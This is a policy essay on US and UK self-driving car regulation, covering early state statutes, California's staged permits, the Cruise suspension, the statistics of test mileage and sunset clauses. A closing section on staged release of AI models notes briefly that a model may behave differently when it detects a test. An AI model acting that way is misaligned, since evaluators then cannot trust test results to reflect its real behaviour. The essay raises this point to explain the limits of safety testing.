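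Smith (2013), in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, summarised a study that tested this claim. Since people may do whatever the law does not prohibit, he looked for a prohibition in treaties, federal law and state law. The most serious candidate was the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. The convention has the force of federal law, so no state can repeal it. Smith thought the test cars complied because the person inside could start them, stop them and intervene. He thought a car with nobody at the wheel would probably comply too, if it drove at least as safely and lawfully as a person, because it would be under control whether its legal driver was a human, a computer or a company.

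State laws caused smaller problems. New York, for example, required drivers to keep a hand on the steering wheel but did not require them to steer with it. Rules like this limit what the person in the car may do without banning self-driving cars.

Smith's argument is strong for cars with a person ready to take over but weaker for empty cars, because there it depends on officials or judges accepting that a computer or company can be a driver. Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?* quotes him acknowledging that the cars' legality depends on interpretation and enforcement, and that a state that welcomes them may find them legal while a resistant one will probably find them illegal.

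California's and Florida's 2012 self-driving car laws both include a finding that the state does not prohibit or specifically regulate the cars. Yet a legislative staff analysis of Florida's bill, shortly before reporting this finding, described Nevada as the only place in the world where people could legally operate the cars on public roads.

### What a law adds when nothing is prohibited

A statute can still assure companies that their cars are legal. This matters to a company that is about to invest heavily, particularly if its cars are only probably legal without the statute and a hostile official could decide otherwise. A statute also lets a state set conditions and withdraw permission. Nevada's department could suspend a testing licence if it had reasonable cause to think a car was unsafe. In neighbouring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, companies needed no special licence,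 so officials had none to suspend.

The statutes also created new restrictions. California's *SB 1298* (2012) allowed manufacturers to test self-driving cars with a trained person in the driver's seat, but barred everyone else from using one on public roads until the state had approved the manufacturer's application. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill at Google's headquarters, and newspapers again reported that a state had legalised the cars, although nobody in California had previously needed permission to use one.

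The Florida Legislature's *CS/HB 1207* (2012) did much less. It allowed anyone with a driving licence to use a self-driving car and called for a report on further legislation from the state's motor vehicle department, but did not order the department to write any rules.

| | Nevada, 2011 | California, 2012 | Florida, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use a car | Holders of a licence endorsement | Manufacturers' testers, and others once the state approves the car | Anyone with a driving licence |
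| Financial cover for testing | Bond of $1–3 million, under department rules | $5 million | $5 million |
| Who writes the details | Motor vehicle department | Motor vehicle department, by 1 January 2015 | Nobody, but a report due by 12 February 2014 |

Florida regulated manufacturers' engineers testing self-driving cars more strictly than ordinary owners. An engineer needed $5 million in insurance and had to be inside the car during testing, while an owner needed only a licence and a car with a few features, such as an off switch and a warning of failures. The drafters apparently assumed that no car would reach ordinary owners until it was ready.

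California's law shows how a small drafting choice can determine what happens when an agency misses a deadline. The legislature left the existing legal position in place until 120 days after the department adopted the required rules, which covered both testing and public use. NCHRP's *Legal Landscape*, a review of state law to June 2018, records that the department adopted its testing rules on 19 May 2014 and that they took effect on 16 September, exactly 120 days later. The department had apparently decided that the testing rules were enough to start the new system. It published its first draft rules for public use in December 2015, almost a year after the deadline, and finished them in 2018. Until then, it had no procedure for approving a car for public use. If the legislature had started the ban only when both sets of rules were ready, the cars would have kept their earlier, probably legal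 status during the delay.

The legislature was more careful about cars with nobody inside. A committee analyst, Howard Posner, had argued against authorising them until the technology was good enough. The final law allowed them, but the department had to hold public hearings on the rules and notify the legislature of each application. An approval could not take effect until 180 days after the application, which would have given legislators time to step in. They repealed the notice and the waiting period in 2017, before the department had approved any driverless car for public use.

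It is hard to confirm that Nevada's law brought the economic development Goldwater promised. The Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun in self-driving car industry* reported in 2015 that Nevada had licensed four companies besides Google and that an official there credited the rules with attracting the truck maker Daimler. But Smith told the newspaper it was "not clear passing a law has led to greater testing anywhere". Arizona's experience gives good reason to doubt that a statute was necessary to attract testing. Its governor ordered state agencies to support testing in 2015, and Uber sent test cars there after leaving San Francisco in late 2016. One of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

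### How the definitions aged

The drafters also had to decide which cars their laws covered. Nevada's law covered any car that "uses artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates to drive itself" without a person's active intervention. It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine imitate human behaviour. By listing components, the legislature tied the law to the design of Google's cars. The law would not have covered a car that navigated by comparing its camera images with a stored map, without satellite positioning.

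Calo complained that the definition was also unclear, even circular, and might cover a Lexus already on sale that could park itself. The department dealt with this in its 2012 rules by excluding driver assistance systems unless the car could carry out all the mechanical operations of driving without a person's active control or continuous monitoring. The legislature did not have to pass another law, which is a good argument for letting agencies write definitions.

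California and Florida described what the technology could do instead of listing its parts. Their laws applied to technology with the capability to drive a car without a human's active control or monitoring, and Tennessee's law used similar wording. This approach was better, but the word "capability" became a problem once carmakers began selling systems that steer and brake on motorways while the driver watches the road. If the driver falls asleep, the car may continue safely for several miles, driving without monitoring even though its maker never designed it to.

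In 2016 the Tennessee General Assembly replaced the broad phrase with a definition based on the tasks involved in driving. The drafters borrowed from the engineering body SAE International, which grades automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). They divided driving into three kinds of task. Operational tasks are steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. Tactical tasks include responding to events and deciding when to change lanes or signal. Strategic tasks are choosing the destination and route. To qualify, a system has to perform the operational and tactical tasks without supervision, at least in certain conditions such as slow traffic jams, and reach a safe state by itself if something fails. The car with the sleeping driver does not qualify, because it depends on a person to handle what it can't.

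The same act kept the broad phrase for a different part of the vehicle code, on video screens in cars, so "autonomous technology" had two meanings in the state's traffic law. A year later neighbouring Arkansas chose the broad phrase and added "for any duration of time", according to NCHRP. Read literally, that wording could cover a car that drives itself unmonitored for ten seconds.

Some legislators still want to specify components. Axios describes a 2026 bill in New Jersey that would require cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, which would effectively ban Tesla's camera-only taxis. If cameras alone prove safe enough, the bill would ban a safe design. A limit on crashes per mile would avoid that mistake, but it is harder to enforce on a small fleet because serious crashes are rare.

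### A driver to ticket

Traffic fines have to be issued to someone, so Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles treated whoever switched on the self-driving system as the driver, even if that person was not in the car. If an owner sent her empty car to collect the shopping and it ran a red light, she would get the ticket.

For texting, the Nevada legislature used a separate 2011 bill to treat a person in a self-driving car as not operating it, so she could use her phone. Nevada law still counted her as the driver if the car broke the speed limit. Each rule was sensible, but the legislature had to decide separately for each purpose who was driving.

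The rule about switching on the system suits a private owner better than a taxi company. In a fleet, the person who starts the car might be a technician, a remote employee or the passenger who presses a button. The early drafters mostly imagined people buying the cars. Nevada's department charged drivers $5 for the endorsement, and California required manufacturers to tell each purchaser in writing what data the car collected. Waymo's passengers buy rides rather than cars, so that clause doesn't entitle them to the notice.

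California's drafters also expected someone to be inside the car. A car approved for public use needed a light in the cabin to show that the system was on, and had to let the operator take over using controls such as the brake, accelerator or steering wheel. Less than two years later, Google announced prototypes with no wheel or pedals. In 2016 the legislature had to pass a special bill for a pilot in Contra Costa County that included two slow driverless shuttles in an office park, because their route crossed a public road.

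Florida later changed its legal definition of the driver. Its current law, *Fla. Stat. 316.85*, treats the driving system itself as the operator and requires no licensed human for a fully self-driving car. This solves the licensing problem but leaves open who pays a fine, since software can't. California was reluctant to call a computer a driver, and its 2016 draft rules made manufacturers responsible for traffic violations. In 2024 it went further and passed a law that lets police issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a self-driving car breaks local traffic rules, according to Route Fifty's *Self-driving cars aren't here yet, but states are getting the rules ready*.

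### How the laws spread and changed

Twenty-one states and Washington, D.C. had passed laws on self-driving vehicles by late 2017 (Stinnesbeck, 2017, *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles*), and NCHRP counted 29 states by June 2018. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) uses a database of laws from 2010 to 2023 to compare state policies on commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing, operator requirements, testing and data privacy. Eighteen states had authorised testing on public roads, but only five had dealt with the privacy of vehicle data. North-eastern states tended to be cautious, while southern states such as Texas and Florida were more permissive.

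Mallinson and colleagues suggest that states compete for business and that companies use this competition to obtain favourable rules. They take both ideas from research on other policies and do not test them on self-driving cars, so their study is good evidence of how much the laws differ but not of why states passed them. Some anecdotes support the idea that states compete. Alex Padilla, who sponsored California's bill, said Nevada's law helped him persuade colleagues that their state had to catch up. In 2024 an official at the National Conference of State Legislatures told Route Fifty that states "don't want to be left behind". Google's role in Nevada and California is the clearest evidence of industry influence.

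Copying also helped the laws spread. *Suggested State Legislation* (2013), a collection of model bills, reprinted Florida's law with a blank for the name of the legislature. The model bill included the finding that the state does not prohibit self-driving cars, so a legislature that copied it would have declared this about its own traffic code whether or not anyone had checked.

Florida and Nevada later loosened their early laws. In 2016 Florida dropped its $5 million insurance requirement and its requirement that a person be inside the car during testing. Nevada's legislature had ordered the state's department in 2011 to write rules and add whatever requirements it thought necessary. In 2017 the state allowed cars to operate without a driver and greatly reduced the department's power. Under Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.100* (2020), the department "may" write rules but cannot impose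 additional requirements, and no rule can take effect for at least 180 days. Local rules on the technology are void.

These changes are evidence against Dickinson and Frazier's claim that legislatures rarely undo a statute. However, they all removed restrictions on an industry that wanted to expand, and nobody had yet built a large business around the old rules.

### The federal gap

In the United States, the federal government traditionally sets safety standards for vehicles, states license drivers, and cities manage their streets. A self-driving car is both vehicle and driver, so setting a standard for how well it drives could fall to either the federal government or the states.

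In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating some aspects of self-driving cars and begun an update of federal safety standards. A similar Senate bill never reached a full Senate vote, and both bills died when that Congress ended. Federal agencies offered voluntary guidelines instead. Axios reported that Congress had still passed no law on self-driving cars by July 2026. That month Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a narrower bill to stop the cars from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

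The administration has acted without Congress. On 3 September 2026 the Department of Transportation published a national strategy. According to the department's summary, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, it promises the first federal standards for how well the cars drive, fewer regulatory barriers, wider commercial use and corridors where the cars can cross state lines easily. The strategy is not binding until the department turns it into regulations.

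Nevada passed its self-driving car bill in 2011, before carmakers, the bill's most likely opponents, had time to organise. States have since found it harder to pass such laws. Axios lists Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois among the states where bills have failed. Unions worried about drivers' jobs have helped to defeat many of them, and companies disagree about what the laws should require. Uber, for example, wants laws that require a network of both human drivers and driverless cars, which would slow Waymo down.

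Self-driving cars may still be allowed on the road when a bill to regulate them fails. Where no statute covers them, their legality depends on Smith's "probably legal" reasoning and on how officials interpret older laws. Minneapolis and New Orleans, like Portland, are trying to write local rules for cars that companies are already testing on their streets. In August, Chenoweth (2026) reported in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that driverless trucks were facing public wariness and lawsuits as they moved from testing to commercial use.

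### Britain's slower route

In 2018 the British government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend legal reforms, to examine how the law should treat self-driving vehicles. They held three rounds of consultation and published their final report in January 2022. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024.

The drafters defined a self-driving car separately from the standard it must meet. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. This resembles California's wording, but it depends on what people are doing and avoids the word "capability". The government then decides whether to authorise each vehicle, using a published statement of safety principles that must aim for the cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent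 human drivers.

The British act also requires a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but still has duties such as keeping it insured. If nobody in the car has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Nevada's rule, by contrast, would have ticketed the woman who sent her empty car shopping.

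Parliament left most of the details to secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers in the act, so the act changes little until they do. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and to allow small commercial pilots of taxi and bus services without a safety driver from spring 2026. On that timetable, the process will have taken about nine years, compared with 14 months in Nevada from Goldwater's conversation with Google to the first testing rules.

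The British drafters could learn from American mistakes, so their definitions will probably need fewer corrections, but companies had to wait years for a law that allowed them to sell driverless rides widely. The act also postpones the hardest decision, which is how to turn "careful and competent" into a standard that testers can measure. Until ministers settle that, manufacturers know that they will be responsible for their cars but not how well the cars have to drive.

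## Permits granted in stages

California decides in stages whether a self-driving car drives well enough, a question Britain has yet to settle. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first permits a company to test its cars with a safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, and finally to open them to the public. The legislature ordered the first rules in a 2012 law, and the department has rewritten them twice since.

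### The three stages

The present rules, the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, date from 28 April 2026 and cover both kinds of testing. To test with a safety driver, a company must show that it has the $5 million in cover required since 2012 and that it has tested the cars under controlled conditions similar to those on the roads it plans to use. Safety drivers must have held a licence for three years and had no drink-driving conviction for ten years. The company must also describe its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. It may carry members of the public but may not charge them.

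To remove the safety driver, a company must complete 50,000 miles in self-driving mode on the roads and in the conditions where it wants to operate. It needs a constant communication link to each car, staff who answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and a published plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the car. It must also tell local authorities where and when it will test.

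The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* governs public use. A company that wants to offer driverless rides must drive another 50,000 miles, this time without a safety driver, and satisfy the department that its system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

| Stage | Test miles needed to enter | Regular data for the state | Length of permit |
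|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None | Monthly: miles, system failures, hard braking | Two years |
| Testing without one | 50,000 (heavy vehicles 500,000) | Monthly: miles, stranded cars, hard braking | Two years |
| Driverless deployment | A further 50,000 (heavy vehicles 500,000) | Quarterly: miles, stranded cars | No end date |

Companies must report crashes at every stage. Once a company deploys its cars, the department gets data less often and no longer receives regular reports of hard braking. Yet hard braking is common and might reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, and a large fleet would produce far more of it than a few test cars.

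After deployment, a company must apply again, normally with another 25,000 test miles, before it can enter a new area, use a new kind of road, change its hours or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Heavy vehicles can do up to four-fifths of their test miles in other states.

The department can also tighten a company's permit by shrinking the fleet, the area or the hours of service, or by requiring a person in the car again. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days' before suspending a deployment permit, but it can act at once against an "imminent hazard". The company gets its permission back after explaining how it has fixed the problem.

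In the language of adaptive planning, California has signposts but no triggers. The rules set no number of stranded cars or crashes at which a company loses its permit, and the law firm Covington points out that they leave "unreasonable risk" undefined. This lets the department respond to failures that nobody foresaw, but it also makes decisions harder for companies to predict and easier for officials to put off. A testing permit lapses unless the department renews it, while a deployment permit continues until the department takes it away.

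### From the first rules to the Cruise suspension

The first testing rules covered only cars with a safety driver, and a one-year permit for ten vehicles and 20 drivers cost $150, according to Autoblog (2014). A two-year permit for the same number of each now costs $3,600.

In February 2018 the department finished rules for driverless testing and public use. The rules set no minimum number of test miles. Among other requirements, a company had to certify that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied it was safe, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The rules excluded trucks while the department and the highway patrol studied them, and the exclusion lasted another eight years.

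The robotaxi company Cruise, owned by General Motors, moved through the stages quickly. Its first deployment permit, in September 2021, confined it to parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour and never in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. A week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

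On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. By then Cruise's cars had driven several million miles without a driver, so this failure appeared long after any 50,000-mile test would have ended.

The department suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It cited the danger and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said the company had shown them video only up to the car's first stop. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so the suspension returned it to the first stage. Cruise never resumed driverless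 service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

The suspension is good evidence that a staged permit can be withdrawn quickly. It also exposed how much the department relied on the company for information. The 2026 rules address this reliance more directly. The department can demand video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash, and it can suspend a deployment permit if the holder misleads it in any report. It can also now order fleet cuts like the one it had to request from Cruise in August 2023.

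### A year to revise the rules

The department published its proposed revision on 25 April 2025. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it took comments on that version until 9 June, on a second from 3 to 18 December, and on a third from 21 January to 5 February 2026. Final approval came on 28 April, a year and three days after the first proposal and 30 months after the Cruise suspension. The 2018 rules also went through three rounds of comment, according to the California DMV (2018), so this pace seems normal.

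The comments improved the rules. The department had required companies to report every "disengagement", meaning every time the self-driving mode was switched off during a test, even as a precaution. A company whose safety drivers took over at the slightest doubt therefore looked worse than one whose drivers waited. Companies now report only cases where a person had to take over because the system failed. The department also dropped a plan to make truck companies list every route, which would have been hard to keep up to date.

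The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced two further changes. Emergency officials can now declare an area closed to self-driving vehicles, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue the notices of noncompliance created by the state's 2024 law. The company must send each notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The rules attach no fine to the notices, so they mainly give the department information that comes from police rather than the company.

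Covington reported that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had vowed to sue over the new rules and that state and federal politicians had promised to overturn them.

### What 50,000 miles can show

The death rate determines what a test of this size can reveal about deaths. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a higher rate, 1.12, for the first half of the year, partly because the council also counts deaths off public roads. One death per 100 million miles is close enough for a rough calculation.

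If r is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of at least one death in n miles is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A car as dangerous as the average human driver has a 1 in 100 million chance of a death per mile, so the chance of a death during a 50,000-mile test is about 1 in 2,000. A car a hundred times as dangerous would still finish the test without killing anyone about 95% of the time. A heavy truck as dangerous as the average vehicle would have about a 1% chance of a death in its million test miles, counting both phases.

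The calculation can also run the other way, to find how many miles without a death would be convincing. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from RAND, use this formula, where C is the level of confidence:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − r)

Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death. A car as dangerous as a human driver would get that far without a death only 5% of the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. The required distance grows as human driving gets safer, and at the early 2026 rate it is about 303 million miles. A single death along the way raises the original 275 million to about 435 million.

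Testing for less serious harms takes fewer miles, but still far more than 50,000. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles implies that a car would need to drive nearly 4 million miles without one. Even minor crashes are too rare for a 50,000-mile test. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles given in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), a car would complete 50,000 miles without a crash about 82% of the time.

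The mileage rule therefore mainly tests basic competence and whether the company can collect and report its data. If the safety driver had to take over every 500 miles, the test would record about 100 system failures, enough for the department to notice. A car that drives well but fails disastrously once in 10 million miles would pass easily.

Some researchers think Kalra and Paddock's question is too narrow. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody builds an autonomous car without gathering evidence first, so the useful question is how much test driving adds to that evidence. Suppose that simulations and engineering analysis leave a 90% chance that a car is ten times safer than a human driver and a 10% chance that it is ten times more dangerous. Ten million miles without a death would cut the chance that it is more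 dangerous to about 4%, while fifty thousand miles would leave it at about 10%.

This is a good argument for requiring a safety case, since nearly all the confidence at approval has to come from it. But the company writes the safety case, and the department reviews it, with outside experts if it wishes. If the starting estimate is too optimistic, 50,000 miles will not correct it.

### Evidence from large fleets

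Waymo's fleet is now big enough to supply much of the missing evidence. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The company puts the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026), which implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. For serious crashes, the reduction was 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

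Those figures come from Waymo, but an independent study had similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million, 68% below the human rate. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people, but weaker evidence that they kill fewer. The 271 million miles almost exactly match Kalra and Paddock's number, but their calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but the death counts in the comparison because the human death rate also includes people who die in crashes that another driver caused. Waymo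 has also changed its software many times, so the early miles are less relevant to today's cars.

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reported that Waymo's fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, it covers 275 million miles in under a year and a half. No test fleet could have driven that far, so the best evidence on serious harm arrived only after states had allowed commercial service. Staged permits can't avoid that order, so the power to pull back at the last stage matters more than the mileage needed to reach it.

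Large fleets also fail in ways that test cars do not. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* describes Waymo cars stopping across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 and jamming traffic again on 4 July 2026. Human drivers also cope badly with blackouts, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so many can fail at once. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. A 100,000-mile test might never include a blackout. California's new reports on stranded cars cover whether several from one company stopped close together, so the department should at least see the pattern.

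### Texas and Arizona

Arizona and Texas let companies carry passengers without going through California's stages. Under a 2018 order from Arizona's governor, a company that wanted to run empty cars had to send the state a written statement that the cars could obey traffic law and stop safely if the system failed. Texas passed a law in 2017 that required no special permit. Companies have needed one since 2026, but it rests largely on their own statements about their vehicles. Neither state set a minimum number of test miles.

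Companies moved faster there. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, but California did not let any company charge for such rides until June 2022. The trucking company Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in spring 2025, a year before California accepted applications to test such trucks. Still, California's permits did not keep the industry away. Waymo gave about 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026 (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The state's wealth and Waymo's home base there probably helped.

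The comparison is much less informative about safety. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 had a safety driver, and California allows that kind of testing at its first stage, so California's rules might not have prevented the death. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later, which shows that a state without staged permits can still stop testing if its governor chooses to.

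Austin's weaker crash record isn't conclusive either, because its roads differ from those of Phoenix and San Francisco and Waymo began service there later. Deaths are too few to compare, since a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would cause only about one per 100 million miles.

The states' records are not independent. Waymo develops one driving system for all of them, so evidence that California requires can make the cars safer in Texas. Cruise also stopped its driverless service nationwide two days after California suspended its driverless permits. Texas and Arizona may have done well with light rules partly because a stricter state was regulating the same companies.

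### Staged release of AI models

AI developers also release some models in stages, but they usually set the conditions and judge whether they have met them without outside review. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, watching for misuse between releases. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before others had similar tools. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model whose capabilities it rates as "high" in areas such as biology and cyberattack.

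Tests of these models have the same statistical limit as test miles. If a model gives no dangerous answer in 10,000 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. At 100 million requests a day, that rate would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers daily. Most would probably do no harm, but a developer worried about one answer that helps someone make a weapon needs to show a far lower rate than 10,000 trials can.

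AI is harder to test than a car for two reasons. Some users work hard to make a model misbehave, while pedestrians rarely try to make a car crash, so trials with ordinary requests understate the risk. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Testers can partly compensate by attacking the model themselves. This finds rare failures much faster than waiting for them, but it doesn't show how often they would occur in normal use.

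A limited release can supply evidence that testing cannot, as Waymo's commercial service did, if the developer records what happens and can withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off users within minutes, but once it publishes the model's files, it cannot return to an earlier stage, so most of the evidence has to come before publication.

AI also develops at a different pace. California took a year to revise its rules, and in that time an AI time horizon that doubles every seven months more than triples. A regulator would therefore need to be able to change the tests and conditions for each stage without repeating the whole process. It would also need its own access to the developer's usage records and incident reports. Otherwise it could have to rely on the developer for a full account of an incident, as California's officials relied on the company to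 show them the whole video in October 2023.

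## Laws that expire, start late or must be reviewed

California's motor vehicle department took a year to revise its rules on self-driving cars, and it could have delayed starting. A legislature that wants a decision by a particular date can write that date into the law with a sunset clause, a delayed-start clause or a mandatory review. A mandatory review requires officials to assess the law by a deadline and report on whether to change it.

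| Device | Who must act | If nobody acts | Evidence that should arrive in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The legislature, to renew the law | The law ends | Whether the law worked and what it cost |
| Delayed start on a fixed date | The legislature, to postpone or repeal the law | The law takes effect, whether or not anyone is ready | Technical standards, guidance and trained staff |
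| Delayed start on a condition | An official, to confirm that the condition holds | The law never starts, unless it also has a latest date | Proof that the regulator or the standards are ready |
| Mandatory review | An agency or independent body, to report | The law continues unchanged | New research and records of harm |

Before a law takes effect, a government can find out whether firms understand their duties, but not whether those duties protect anyone. A law with a sunset clause is in force from the beginning, so its effects can be measured if someone funds the work.

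### Expiry dates in practice

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the American legal scholar Jacob Gersen explains how a sunset clause reverses the effect of blocking a bill. Repealing a law normally requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, so any one of them can usually keep it alive. If the law is temporary, any one of them can usually end it by refusing to renew it. Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks because legislators can decide again with better information. The agency that runs the programme also has a reason to share what it knows, since it needs legislators' votes for renewal.

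In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), a comparison of American, German and Dutch practice, Sofia Ranchordás argues that people can plan around a law's expiry date if it is announced in advance. Lawyers often object that nobody can plan around a law that may disappear, but she replies that a permanent law that no longer fits its subject doesn't offer much certainty either. She wants an evaluation to accompany the expiry date.

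Texas has one of the best documented records. Since 1977, most Texas agencies have had a date, usually every 12 years, on which they cease to exist unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them. Before that date the agency assesses itself, and the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission spend months checking its work and publish recommendations. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds hearings. The legislature has abolished a little over 40 agencies and merged about 50 into others. It has continued most of the rest, often with changes.

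This is fair evidence that an expiry date backed by a permanent review staff leads to real changes, although nobody knows which of them Texas would have made anyway. Texas is also one of the states that kept their sunset laws. Colorado passed the first state sunset law for agencies in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1981. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and closed few sizable agencies.

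Sunset clauses can also end a bad law without a vote to repeal it. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the American government, expired in March 1801.

Expiry dates have had more mixed results for surveillance powers. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations and was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed it repeatedly, sometimes for only a few months. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. When the power came up for renewal in June 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly, then restored it with a ban on bulk collection. The expiry date gave reformers a vote they might not otherwise have had. But the evidence that persuaded Congress came from a leak,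 and Congress had passed the earlier renewals while most of the public did not know how the government was using the power.

### How often reviews happen

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, tried to find out how often American agencies revisit and update their existing rules. They collected 32 federal initiatives meant to do this, starting from a 1996 summary of agency reports and then asking lawyers and officials for more examples. Nineteen came from agencies responsible for health, safety or the environment, four from agencies in fields such as defence and banking, and nine covered the whole government.

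Each initiative had to meet two criteria. The government had to have carried it out and made substantive changes to its rules. The initiative also had to involve what McCray and colleagues call planned adaptation, meaning a prior commitment to reconsider the policy from scratch and an organised effort to gather new evidence for that purpose.

More than half of the initiatives failed the first criterion. Six of them were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Others changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence but left the rules as they were. The federal road safety regulator, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

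Five of the 32 programmes met both criteria: the reviews of national air quality standards, the aviation safety system, the monitoring of medicines after approval, and the nutrition standards for people and for animals. McCray and colleagues found their cases by asking around, so five in 32 is a poor estimate of how common such programmes are. The survey is better evidence of how promised reviews fail.

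The air quality programme is the most developed of the five. In 1977 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standard for each major pollutant every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider a new standard. For particulate matter, or fine dust and soot, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. The agency at first regulated visible smoke. As studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, it moved to particles under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5.

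McCray and colleagues cite estimates that the Clean Air Act produced about three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation, and that 90% of the Act's benefits came from controlling particulates. If both estimates are right, the particulate rule, which officials have rethought several times, produced about two-thirds of all the benefits.

The agency nevertheless missed its five-year deadlines, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. The old standards stayed in force, so people kept the protection they had. Under a sunset clause, a late review might have left them with no standard.

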